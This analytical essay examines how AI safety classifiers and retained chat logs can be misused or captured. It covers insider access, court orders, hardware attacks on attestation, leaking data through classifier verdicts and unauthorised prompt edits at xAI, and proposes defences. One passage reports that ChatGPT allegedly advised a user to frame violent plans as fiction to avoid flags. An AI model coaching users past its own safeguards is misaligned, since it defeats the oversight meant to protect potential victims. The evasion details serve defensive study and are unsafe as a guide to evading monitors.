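The employee route has a precedent at Twitter. In November 2019 US prosecutors charged two former employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said Alzabarah, an engineer, looked up more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015, including at least 33 that Saudi police had asked Twitter about. The data included email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses, which can be enough to identify an anonymous critic. Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him and has not stood trial. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022.

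Alzabarah's searches averaged about 33 accounts a day, which should have stood out because he was an engineer with no need to look up users. A dishonest safety reviewer would be harder to spot, because looking up that many accounts could be part of a normal day's work.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes some protection against this. Staff cannot read retained conversations by default, only a small group of approved reviewers can open them, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Some customers can also get access logs. A log deters reviewers who expect somebody to read it, but it doesn't by itself stop them from opening a conversation the first time. Customer access logs may matter more, because a customer could notice that someone had opened a conversation for no apparent reason.

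A legal demand can override the retention period. In its copyright case against OpenAI, the *New York Times* argued that chats users had deleted might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete. The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and much of the API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or zero-retention customers. The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. In November the magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

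The newspaper wanted evidence about its articles, not about individual users, and the 20 million chats were a sample of ordinary traffic. The case still shows that a court can suspend a promise to delete chats after 30 days. Removing names also protects people less in chats than in tables of figures, because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in the text.

### Reporting users to the police

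A provider can also pass on a record without being asked. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

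O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. OpenAI has since made the test more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new criteria. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds.

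The classifier had flagged the right account eight months earlier, so if anything failed, it was the decision about what to do next. The ban may also have left reviewers unable to monitor the user, who had a second account that OpenAI found only after the police released her name. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* relays a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT advised her, on the second account, to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid further flags.

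OpenAI currently flags conversations with classifiers, lists of known images and other automated tools. Trained staff assess the flagged conversations, and investigators examine a smaller group of cases in more depth using structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Users can appeal a ban, but an appeal cannot reverse any action the police have already taken.

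A looser test will also refer more harmless people to the police. On a service with 300 million users, one mistaken referral per 100,000 users would affect 3,000 people. Someone who took over an account could also get its owner investigated by writing threats from it. Checking for a recent login from a new device would help detect this.

Canada's government has proposed chatbot rules in Bill C-34, which was still before Parliament in late September. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) describes a duty on chatbot companies to reduce harmful content and have crisis procedures for self-harm, suicide and violence, but does not mention a duty to report users. The law firm Osler, in *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, says the bill would probably cover public assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude but not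 a company's internal assistant.

Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, opposes reporting every disturbing conversation, which would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. He equally opposes a private threshold that nobody outside the company can examine. The bill would create a regulator and make companies publish safety plans with evidence that their measures work. This evidence could expose a badly chosen threshold, provided it includes cases that fell just below the threshold.

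US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so even zero-retention services keep flagged images. OpenAI's test for referring threats of violence is its own policy, which it can change.

### The case for keeping records and the case for deleting them

Anthropic's main reason for its 30-day rule is that some attacks look harmless one request at a time. An attacker may send hundreds of versions of a blocked request until one gets through, or spread a spying campaign over many accounts. The theft of a customer's key may show up only as a change in the account's usual behaviour. The company expected the rule to be unpopular with customers used to zero retention, according to a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

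This is a good reason to keep some data for a while. It is a weaker reason to keep it for 30 days in particular, because Anthropic's explanation includes no figures for how many attacks a shorter window would miss. It also doesn't justify keeping scores for seven years.

Appeals and audits also need records. Users cannot properly contest a ban if the text that led to it is gone, and an investigator who suspects that someone secretly set the classifier to block a topic has to see which requests it blocked. But an appeal needs only the records of the disputed case, and an audit can often use a sample with the account names removed.

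Deletion has the advantage that nobody can steal, misuse or demand what no longer exists. How much a shorter period helps depends on how long an intruder stays. Someone who copies everything available on arrival and keeps copying for D days gets

R + D

days of records, where R is the retention period. For a five-day intrusion, cutting R from two years to 30 days reduces the loss from 735 days to 35. For a 300-day intrusion, even cutting R from 30 days to zero only reduces it from 330 to 300.

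### Designs that expose less

The table compares four designs. The entries follow from how each one works, and nobody appears to have tested them against each other.

| Design | Coordinated misuse | Appeals | What a dishonest employee could read alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only | Large surges | No | Totals |
| Text for 30 days | Patterns within that window | If the user appeals in time | Whatever the access rules allow |
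| Encrypted text that two people must open | Only what software finds before encryption, or what both agree to open | Yes | Nothing |
| Text held by the customer, scanned by the provider's software | Patterns the software can find | Yes, if the customer shares the text | The provider's alerts |

Counts are safest for large groups. A single self-harm flag from an office of four people nearly identifies someone, so an operator should suppress small counts or combine them.

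For the third design, the system encrypts each record with a key K. It draws a random string A of the same length and computes

B = K ⊕ A,

where ⊕ flips each bit of K wherever A has a 1. One person holds A and the other holds B. Either string alone looks random, but A ⊕ B gives back K. This would stop a lone insider like the one prosecutors described at Twitter. It would not stop company leaders who could instruct both people, or a court that could order them both to comply. Giving B to an outside body would make the first harder, at the cost of delay when a threat is urgent.

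OpenAI and Anthropic are both building versions of the fourth design. In OpenAI's version, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), software looks for patterns across requests while the customer holds either the data or the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff see only an alert's category and severity. Anthropic's version, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, can keep the records in the customer's own cloud account and sends flags directly to the customer, without review by Anthropic employees.

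These systems keep the text away from the provider's staff, but the scanning software still has to read it, so an intruder who controlled that software could read it too. The short alert OpenAI receives is also informative, since a severe biology alert from a named drug company could interest a competitor even without the prompt.

Under Anthropic's system, customers have to staff the alert queue themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A bank may prefer this because its own staff are already cleared to read client files. Its employees might object that the bank could then read the flagged conversations and use them for purposes other than security.

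Both schemes are for businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's scheme does not cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT, where people are most likely to write about their health, their families or a wish to hurt someone.

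## Isolation, limited powers and verifiable software

A classifier has to read the messages it scans, but it does not need to rewrite answers, hold provider keys or contact other computers. An operator that withholds those powers limits what an intruder gains by taking over the classifier. The operator can also publish evidence of which classifier is running, so that customers do not have to rely on its assurances.

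### A classifier that can only answer "allow" or "flag"

The least powerful classifier that is still useful receives a text and returns one of two words. The operator runs it in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no outgoing network connection, no keys and no permission to change its own files. Separate enforcement code receives the verdict and then blocks the request, switches models or writes the log entry.

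An intruder inside such a classifier can still read every text, but can only use the verdicts to send anything out. If flags normally make up a share p of verdicts, each verdict can carry on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits without changing the flag rate. At 0.05%, the rate in the trial of Anthropic's newer system, H is about 0.006 bits. Smuggling out one message of 1,000 characters, stored as 8,000 bits, would take about 1.3 million requests, and the intruder would need some way to watch the verdicts. A classifier that returns a written explanation could leak the same message in a single reply.

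Many operators need a classifier that can give more than two possible answers. Anthropic, for example, chooses the substitute model by category. A fixed list of eight answers carries at most three bits per request, which is still very little. A score with many decimal places carries more, so the operator should round it.

A captured classifier with so little power can still block harmless requests or let an accomplice's requests through. But if the enforcement code sends it only the text, without the account name, a tampered classifier can identify people only from what they write, which is unreliable. Exemption lists and account trust signals would then belong in the enforcement code. This makes that code a more attractive target, though it can be short enough for people to review line by line.

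### Where the filter runs

In the simplest layout, the filter runs inside the gateway process, as LiteLLM's custom filters do, and can reach the gateway's keys.

Moving the filter to a separate service keeps the keys away from it, but an intruder in the gateway can still ignore its verdicts. An operator that also controls the model server can prevent this by having the filter sign each approval together with a hash of the exact text, and having the model server reject any request without a valid approval. Without the hash, an intruder could get a harmless text approved and then send a different one. Even with signed approvals, an intruder could read requests and rewrite answers on their way back.

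In the third layout, the separate service also has its own logins, build system and staff, or belongs to another company. In the October attack on LiteLLM, one owner's token gave control of all the company's code repositories, so a filter kept in those repositories would also have been exposed.

| Layout | What an intruder in the filter gets | What an intruder in the gateway gets | Typical extra delay per check |
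|---|---|---|---|
| Filter inside the gateway process | All traffic, the keys and control of the gateway | The same | Almost none |
| Separate service, same administrators | The texts it checks and control of its verdicts | Traffic and keys; can skip the filter unless the model server demands signed approvals | About a millisecond within one data centre |
| Separate service, separate administrators | The same as in the row above | The same, but a stolen gateway administrator's login does not open the filter | About a millisecond nearby, tens of milliseconds over long distances |

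The delays are rough figures for ordinary networks, not measurements of classifiers. For an input check, they are small next to the 50 to 90 milliseconds that a typical guard model takes. They add up faster for output checks, which repeat as the answer is generated. If the service pauses to check a 1,000-token answer every 20 tokens, the 50 checks add 0.05 seconds at one millisecond each, or 1.5 seconds at 30 milliseconds each.

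Separation also gives intruders more places to read traffic. Suppose each of the two services has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, and the break-ins are independent. An attacker who wants to read requests needs to break into only one service, so the yearly risk rises to about 4%. An attacker who wants to get prohibited requests past signed approvals and the gateway's own checks needs to break into both, so that risk falls to 0.04%. Shared administrators make the second risk much higher, because one stolen login may open both services.

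An activation probe has to run alongside the model on the inference server, so the operator can move only the later decision about its score elsewhere. An intruder on that server can falsify the score before the decision is made. Zhou and colleagues found that one poisoned document can slow down all the agents that share a guard service, so isolation should extend to computing capacity.

### From source code to a running classifier

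Separating the services does not help if the operator installs a malicious filter. To check what it is installing, the operator needs provenance, a record of where each file came from and who changed it. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file.

The operator first pins dependencies by listing the exact version and hash of every outside component. The installer then rejects anything else, including a newer release. Pinning protected users of LiteLLM's Docker image in March 2026. It does not help if the chosen version was already malicious, and it delays security fixes until somebody updates the list.

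The team that trained the classifier computes a hash of the model's weights, configuration and any adapters, and signs the hash with a private key. Before loading these files, the serving machine checks the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who replaces the weights can't produce a valid signature without the private key. The key should be on a different machine from the one that trains or serves the model, or an intruder who gets access to the model may get the key too.

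The classifier's policy should also be signed, as a bundle containing the rules, the threshold, the exemption list and a version number. The serving machine should refuse any version older than the last one it accepted, so that an attacker can't reinstall an old policy whose signature is still valid. If the log entry for each verdict includes the bundle's hash, an investigator can later tell which rules applied. Services that let each request carry its own policy would need to record a policy hash for every request.

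A signature proves who released a file but doesn't prove that the file does only what its publisher claims. LiteLLM's own release process signed the malicious version in October. A base-model supplier that plants a hidden function can still give the weights a valid signature, and so can a company whose leaders have ordered a secret change to the policy.

Reproducible builds also let outsiders check that a published file matches its public source code, because anyone who compiles the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Anyone who had rebuilt the March releases of LiteLLM this way would have found a mismatch, because the attackers changed the published package but not the public source. The method works poorly for model weights. Training the same model twice usually gives slightly different weights, partly because graphics cards may add numbers in a different order.

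Finally, the operator publishes the hash of every release in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. Such logs usually arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash combines two from the level below, up to a single root. Changing any old entry changes the root. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million releases, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The log reveals only that a secret policy changed and when. But the operator could show one log to a targeted customer and another to everyone else, so customers or auditors have to compare roots.

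### Attestation and encrypted memory

Attestation shows which release a server is running, which a log of releases cannot show. When the server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. A customer's device can compare the measurement with the public log before it sends any data.

The same chips encrypt the memory of a protected virtual machine, so the cloud company's own administrators should not be able to read or change it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the system extends this protection to graphics cards by encrypting the links between the processor and the card and between cards. This protects prompts, activations, answers and weights, and the card releases its session keys only after the attestation succeeds.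 *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that the protected virtual machine on the processor holds the sensitive data before it reaches the card and can configure the card. If an attacker compromises that machine, the graphics card's own protections are of little use.

The measurement covers what the server loads at launch. A guard that receives its policy with each request could therefore pass attestation and then enforce any rule. To close this gap, the measured software must either reject policies without a valid signature or include each policy's hash in its reports.

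### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, to run AI requests too large for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service that even the company's own staff should be unable to look into. Before sending a request, the phone and the network around it go through roughly these steps:

1. The phone leaves the user's identity out of the routing information and attaches a single-use credential that Apple cannot link to the person. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address.
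2. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work across servers, suggests a small group of them. It has no identifying information about the user.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate and confirms that its measurement matches a release in the public log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it. The load balancer has no key.

The servers run only code that Apple has signed, and the model files have the same protection against changes. The servers have no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in and type commands, and no general-purpose log. Only measurements that Apple specified in advance can leave the machine. The server deletes each request after answering it.

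Apple committed to publishing the complete software image of every Private Cloud Compute release, along with some of the security-critical source code. According to *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can download the releases, check that the log is consistent, and start the software on an ordinary Mac. They can also modify the software and run it with demonstration models.

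Apple logs a release's hash before phones will trust it, but may publish the software up to 90 days later, so a malicious release could handle requests during that time. Researchers would probably catch it afterwards, and Apple could not quietly remove the evidence, which should deter a company that cares about its reputation.

If an operator put a classifier inside such a system, any change an intruder made to the weights or a built-in policy would change the measurement. Singling out one account would also be difficult, because requests arrive without names. But the operator would have to give up the 30-day records that Anthropic uses to find attacks spread over many requests. It also could not offer looser rules to verified customers unless their requests carried some proof of membership.

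### Physical attacks on protected servers

All of this depends on the hardware measuring and signing correctly. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that someone who can open the server can subvert this process on widely used Intel and AMD chips.

Each physical attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Two of the attacks exploit a weakness in the memory encryption. To keep large servers fast, the chips always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same scrambled text (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*). An attacker who records enough scrambled text can recognise repeated values.

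Battering RAM, from 2025, used a board that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the team's university. The board made two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker could reach protected data through the wrong address. The attack worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, from the same year, monitored newer DDR5 memory and built a dictionary matching encrypted data to its original values. On Intel machines, the key that signs attestation reports passes through main memory, so an attacker could extract it and forge reports. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics cards.

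*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes the contents of DDR5 memory without having to read it, using a board whose parts cost $159. When the processor tries to write to memory, the board causes an error in the command and blocks the alert that should report it. The memory module discards the write, and the processor keeps reading the old data. The encryption does not prevent this because it doesn't check whether data is current. Old data still decrypts correctly, just as an old signed policy still passes a signature check if it has no version number.

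On Intel's system, the attacker uses the missing writes to gain control of the tables that map protected memory, then overwrites the launch measurement of their own virtual machine. The chip signs the false measurement, so the report looks valid. A server with a tampered classifier could therefore pass as one running the published version. The forgery works even with Intel's stronger, optional memory protection. Reading another customer's memory worked only in the default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's system as more limited.

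Intel and AMD are unlikely to fix this soon. Intel's statement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and both companies gave a similar answer about DDRop. Sakurai notes that a real fix needs new hardware. An older Intel design for consumer computers resisted attacks that rely on repeated ciphertext, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

Two other attacks in 2026 did not require physical access to the machine. In Fabricked, a malicious host skips a step that should lock the routing of memory traffic while an AMD server starts. The host can then read protected memory and forge reports, which succeeded every time in the researchers' tests. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD has released firmware updates.

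Shen and Qin attacked AMD's older Milan chips. Each firmware version on these chips has a secret seed for its signing key, and the chip derives the older seeds from the newer ones,

s₍ₙ₋₁₎ = hash(sₙ).

An intruder who breaks old firmware therefore should not be able to work out the seed for a newer version. But Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed at the top of the chain, which yields all the others. They could then forge a report for any firmware version. An update cannot restore trust in a chip once someone has copied its root seed, so customers may have to reject that chip.

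### What the hardware attacks leave standing

A remote hacker who breaks into a host but has no physical access, directly or through someone else, still faces encrypted memory if the operator has installed AMD's updates or uses unaffected chips. Attestation therefore remains worthwhile for a company that rents servers in a well-guarded data centre. The demonstrations were on Intel and AMD hardware, while Apple's servers use its own chips. Apple also photographs components before sealing each server and fits a tamper switch, but these precautions depend on Apple carrying them out.

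Attestation is weakest against people who own the building that houses the servers or can demand access to it. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their board could be installed by dishonest technicians, through tampering during delivery, or through access compelled by governments. A customer who wants proof that the provider has not secretly redirected its classifier is worried about some of the same people.

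Sakurai, who works at a company that develops confidential computing, proposes that customers also check which organisation manages a machine. That organisation issues a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the customer compares it with the identifier in the attestation evidence. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. An older approach, which uses a separate security chip or software that imitates one, takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. AMD and Intel have comparable schemes, but AMD's is only for cloud providers and Intel's covers only Intel chips. The certificate can expose a server that an attacker runs in a private building, but the proposal relies on the organisation to guard its own machines, so it doesn't protect against that organisation.

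Checking a machine's identity also helps with a flaw in the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that a customer can verify a genuine server and still encrypt data to a malicious one. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led tests of seven ways to tie the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this kind of relay. The flaw affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp.

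Another approach, described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), does not rely on trusted processors. A device on the network hashes all the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers, and an inspector can later choose some of the hashes and recompute the corresponding answers. Hashing the traffic in small pieces creates many records, but if a whole month were hashed together, the inspector would have to recompute a month of work.

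Recomputing verdicts could expose the narrow ban in the earlier example, which added 90 flags to 10 million requests a day. An inspector who recomputed a random 1% of one day's verdicts with the declared weights and policy would have about a 59% chance of finding at least one mismatch. A 3% sample would raise that to 93%. If the operator made the classifier's arithmetic repeatable, a mismatch would be hard to explain as a change in traffic, unlike a small rise in total flags. Recomputing would miss a hidden function in the declared weights, since the recomputed verdict would be the same.

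### Match lists that the public can check

Cryptography can prove some facts about a list of forbidden pictures to people who are not allowed to see the list. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents such proofs for systems that compare users' pictures with hashes of child sexual abuse material.

They started from designs like the one Apple proposed in 2021. According to Bellare's *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, users of Apple's version do not learn what is on the list of pictures it checks for. Apple does not see pictures that fail to match, and does not learn that an account has any matches until their number passes a set threshold. This protects ordinary pictures, but users have to trust that the list contains only what Apple says it does.

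Scheffler and colleagues add three kinds of public verification:

- Outside groups can certify that they approve the list. A user could then check that, for example, child-protection organisations in two countries had both approved the current version.
- The operator can prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, without revealing what is on it.
- Users eventually learn if one of their pictures produced a false match. An operator that used the list to search for political pictures could not keep every such match secret forever.

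The proofs would make the hotel-room attack harder, but outside reviewers might still approve the altered pictures. The journalist could ask for a proof that photographs of the room are not on the list. If the system accepts near matches, the proof would have to show that no entry on the list is within the matching distance of those photographs.

Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing systems. Their code, listed on Ecosyste.ms as *citp/public-verification*, adapts the protocols to Apple's design. Computing may be a smaller burden than the human work, because the outside groups need people who may lawfully view the material and must approve every update. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it.

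### Whether a learned classifier could offer the same proofs

Outside groups could easily sign the hash of a classifier's weights, but their approval would mean less than it would for a match list, where a reviewer can look at the picture behind each entry and judge whether it belongs. Nobody can check billions of weights that way, and some backdoors would escape every efficient test. Certifying a written policy makes more sense because reviewers can read it in full, although they would also need evidence that the classifier follows it.

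As a rough equivalent of the second proof, an operator could publish a hash of its secret weights and then prove that those weights return "allow" for a particular newspaper article. Such proofs, called zero-knowledge proofs, take more computing power to produce as the computation they cover grows. A proof for a probe alone would take much less than one for a guard model, but the probe's input comes from the main model, so a complete proof would also have to cover the main model's far larger computation.

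Even a proof that needed little computation would cover only one text. A classifier might allow an article and block a paraphrase of it, whereas a picture is either on a list or not. The operator could prove that the verdicts on thousands of texts were correct and still hide a trigger that none of those texts contained.

Late notification is the safeguard that is best suited to content classifiers. A service could promise to tell users about every flag after a few weeks, including flags that had no visible effect at the time. The delay would slow attackers' attempts to probe the classifier. Whether a flag was a false alarm would often remain a matter of opinion, because there is no original picture to compare the flagged content with.

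Hardware may offer a substitute for such proofs that takes less computation. *PAL*M* (2026) uses a protected Intel virtual machine and an Nvidia graphics card to attest to properties of a large generative model. An auditor could use the same idea to test a secret classifier on texts of their choice and get a signed result without seeing the weights. *PAL*M* assumes there are no attacks on the memory connection, so the auditor would also need to trust whoever has access to the machine.

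### Controls against each form of capture

Few of these controls have a measured effect on a captured classifier. The last column gives the evidence for each, and "reasoned" means the benefit follows from the design alone.

| Control | Capture it makes harder | What it does not stop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Allow" or "flag" as the only output | Rewriting answers, stealing keys, copying texts out | Wrong verdicts | Reasoned |
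| Filter in a separate service | Reaching the gateway through the filter | A gateway that ignores verdicts | Reasoned |
| Signed approvals and separate administrators | Switching the filter off from the gateway | An intruder in both services | Reasoned |
| Pinned dependencies | Automatic installation of a malicious update | A pinned version that is already malicious | One incident: LiteLLM's Docker image in March 2026 |
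| Signed model files | Replacement of the weights by an intruder | A hidden function from the signer | Reasoned |
| Signed, numbered policies | Secret edits and the return of old rules | An order from the operator's leaders | Reasoned |
| Reproducible builds | Changes between source code and release | Malicious source code, hidden functions in weights | Reasoned |
| Public log of releases | A secret version for one customer | A harmful release that nobody examines | In use at Apple, effect not measured |
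| Attestation and encrypted memory | Changes by an intruder on the host | Physical access, software flaws in the chip | Tested: researchers broke it on Intel and AMD chips |
| Certificate of who manages the machine | Impersonation by an attacker's own server | The organisation that manages it | Delay measured at about 5 milliseconds, protection reasoned |
| Recomputed verdicts | Undeclared weights or rules | Hidden functions in the declared weights | Reasoned |
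| Public proofs about a match list | Secret additions to the list | Altered pictures that reviewers approve | Working code, no test against a real attacker |

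## Approving changes and detecting tampering

Signed policies and attestation can prove which rules a classifier is running, but someone still has to decide who may write those rules and notice when the classifier stops working as intended.

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how easily one person can change a live system. In February 2025 an employee edited Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot reads before each conversation, to make it ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone to confirm the change. Users spotted the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company reversed the change.

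In May someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that whoever made the change got around xAI's review process for prompt changes. The company promised extra checks on employees and, according to VentureBeat, began publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could review every change. Newer guard models also take their policy as text, so an employee could redirect one of these classifiers with a similar edit.

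### One policy change, step by step

An operator can make this harder by giving four jobs to different people: writing a policy, approving it, deploying it and reading the logs. Suppose a biology classifier keeps blocking ordinary questions about storing vaccines, and a policy writer wants to add an exception. The table shows the steps this change would go through in a strict version of the process.

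| Step | Whom it stops | Who could still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The writer files the new text with a reason and a list of the accounts it affects | An employee who wants to leave no record | A writer who gives a false reason |
| 2. Software runs the old and new policies on the same test requests and lists every verdict that differs | A writer who describes a broad change as a narrow one | A writer whose change affects only requests outside the test |
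| 3. Someone from another team reads the text and the list, then approves that exact version with a physical security key | A lone employee, or an intruder with the writer's password | Two employees working together |
| 4. Deployment software installs only the approved version, using a login that expires within an hour | An employee who edits the text after approval, or an intruder with an old login | An intruder who controls the deployment software |
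| 5. A log reviewer, who cannot write, approve or deploy, compares the running policy with the approved one | An administrator who skipped a step | Company leaders who instruct everyone involved, or a government that orders them to |

The approval in step 3 has to come from a second person. Requiring a second account does not guarantee that, because one attacker can steal the credentials for both, as the two stolen tokens in the October attack on LiteLLM showed. A physical key that the approver has to touch is much harder to steal over the internet. Changes to the approval rules also need two people, or an intruder with one powerful login could remove the rules.

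Policy writers should not choose their own approvers. Suppose 20 people can write policies, 20 others can approve them, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to abuse the job. The chance that both groups contain such a person is about 3%, and a dishonest writer who knows which approver is dishonest could then get any change through. If the system picks the approver at random, each attempt has only a 1% chance of reaching a dishonest one. In the other 99% of cases, an honest colleague sees the proposal and may report it.

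Exemptions also need an end date. With a 90-day limit, an accomplice's exemption would need a new approval about four times a year, preferably from a different person each time.

Even when the order comes from the company's leaders or a government, the steps require more people to know about it and leave a record that an outside auditor could later find.

### Emergency changes

An operator can't always wait for approval, for example when a new jailbreak is spreading. But changes that skip the usual checks can accidentally do a lot of damage, as happened on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. Cloudflare's bot classifier scores every request for signs that a program sent it, and websites can use the score to block requests.

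Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a database change that filled the classifier's configuration file with duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features (the traits the classifier uses), and the traffic-handling software had room for 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the newer version of the software crashed. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots also blocked people. Staff at first suspected an attack, and most traffic recovered only after about three hours.

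Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that new software had to pass several tests before it reached all customers, but a configuration change reached the whole network within seconds. By May 2026 Cloudflare had introduced gradual release and automatic rollback for configuration too. If a server can't read a new file, it now keeps using the last good one.

An AI provider could do the same with a classifier's policy, which would usually be better than letting everything through or blocking everything. But someone who preferred the old rules could damage each new file on purpose, so the provider needs an alarm for servers that stay on an old version. Gradual release would also do little to catch a narrow ban, because it catches changes that cause errors or other visible trouble, and 90 extra flags among 10 million requests would cause neither.

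During the outage, Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. The company has since built backup access, known as "break glass" access, to 18 important services and rehearsed using it with more than 200 employees. This emergency access makes repairs faster, but a dishonest employee could declare an emergency to avoid review.

An AI provider could reduce that risk by limiting what one person can do alone. For example, the person on duty might restore an earlier approved policy or tighten a rule for 24 hours, but not add an exemption. Another team would review every emergency change afterwards. Under these rules, one person could still secretly impose a ban for a day, but would need a second person to extend it.

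### What developers and official guidance require

Published security rules cover model weights in much more detail than safeguards. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), employees need a physical key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to access the weights, and their access expires automatically. Anthropic also requires additional reviews for some changes to the code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure. Those repositories may also contain its classifiers' policies and exemption lists, but the report doesn't specify this.

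Anthropic checks that customers exempted from its classifiers are legitimate organisations, have basic security and have followed the usage policy. It continues to monitor them and can turn the classifiers back on. The published procedure sets no automatic end date for exemptions, although Anthropic sets one for its own employees' access to model weights.

Some measures that protect model weights don't protect a classifier's settings. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which works because the weights are very large files. Someone may be able to redirect a classifier by changing only a few words in its settings, without taking any data out.

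The same security standard covers "basic insiders" but excludes sophisticated ones and those working for a state. Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025; before then, it covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state (Anthropic, 2026). An employee who could hide a policy change among ordinary false alarms might well count as sophisticated.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further for future systems that could automate AI research. It recommends controls or monitoring that would stop even the chief executive from getting around the company's internal usage rules. Anthropic makes this recommendation to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone. It does plan to collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. The policy concerns catastrophic risks, so it would be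 relevant if someone disabled a bioweapons filter, but probably not if someone secretly blocked criticism of a ministry.

RAND, an American research organisation, defines five security levels in its report on securing weights, which it calls "the critical leverage point". The talk *Security* summarises level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 against criminal groups or insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the company a priority target. The speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were moving from level 2 to level 3. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the levels to technical know-how. Both reports deal mainly with the theft of secrets, which does not include an insider loosening a classifier for a friend.

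The US standards agency NIST is preparing sets of security controls for AI systems, and it lists weights, training data and configuration settings among the components to protect. A classifier's threshold is a configuration setting in the ordinary sense of the term. NIST will draw the controls from its general catalogue, which already includes separation of duties and approval of configuration changes, so it could apply both to safeguards without writing new ones.

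The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers unauthorised network access, theft of unreleased weights and insider threats, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Under the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their risk mitigations work. A company could reasonably read this as a reason to test for tampering as well as for jailbreaks, but the principle is too general to guide that testing.

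### Canary prompts

The simplest continuous test is to send canary prompts and check that the verdicts have not changed. Suppose a change alters a share p of the verdicts in one subject area, and the operator has n canaries chosen at random from that area. The chance that the change affects none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%, so the operator would usually notice. Detecting a change that altered only 0.1% of verdicts with the same reliability would take about 3,000 canaries. A guard with 27 categories, like the one in *HaloGuard 2.0*, would need 8,100 canaries to have 300 in each, a small number for a service that handles millions of requests a day.

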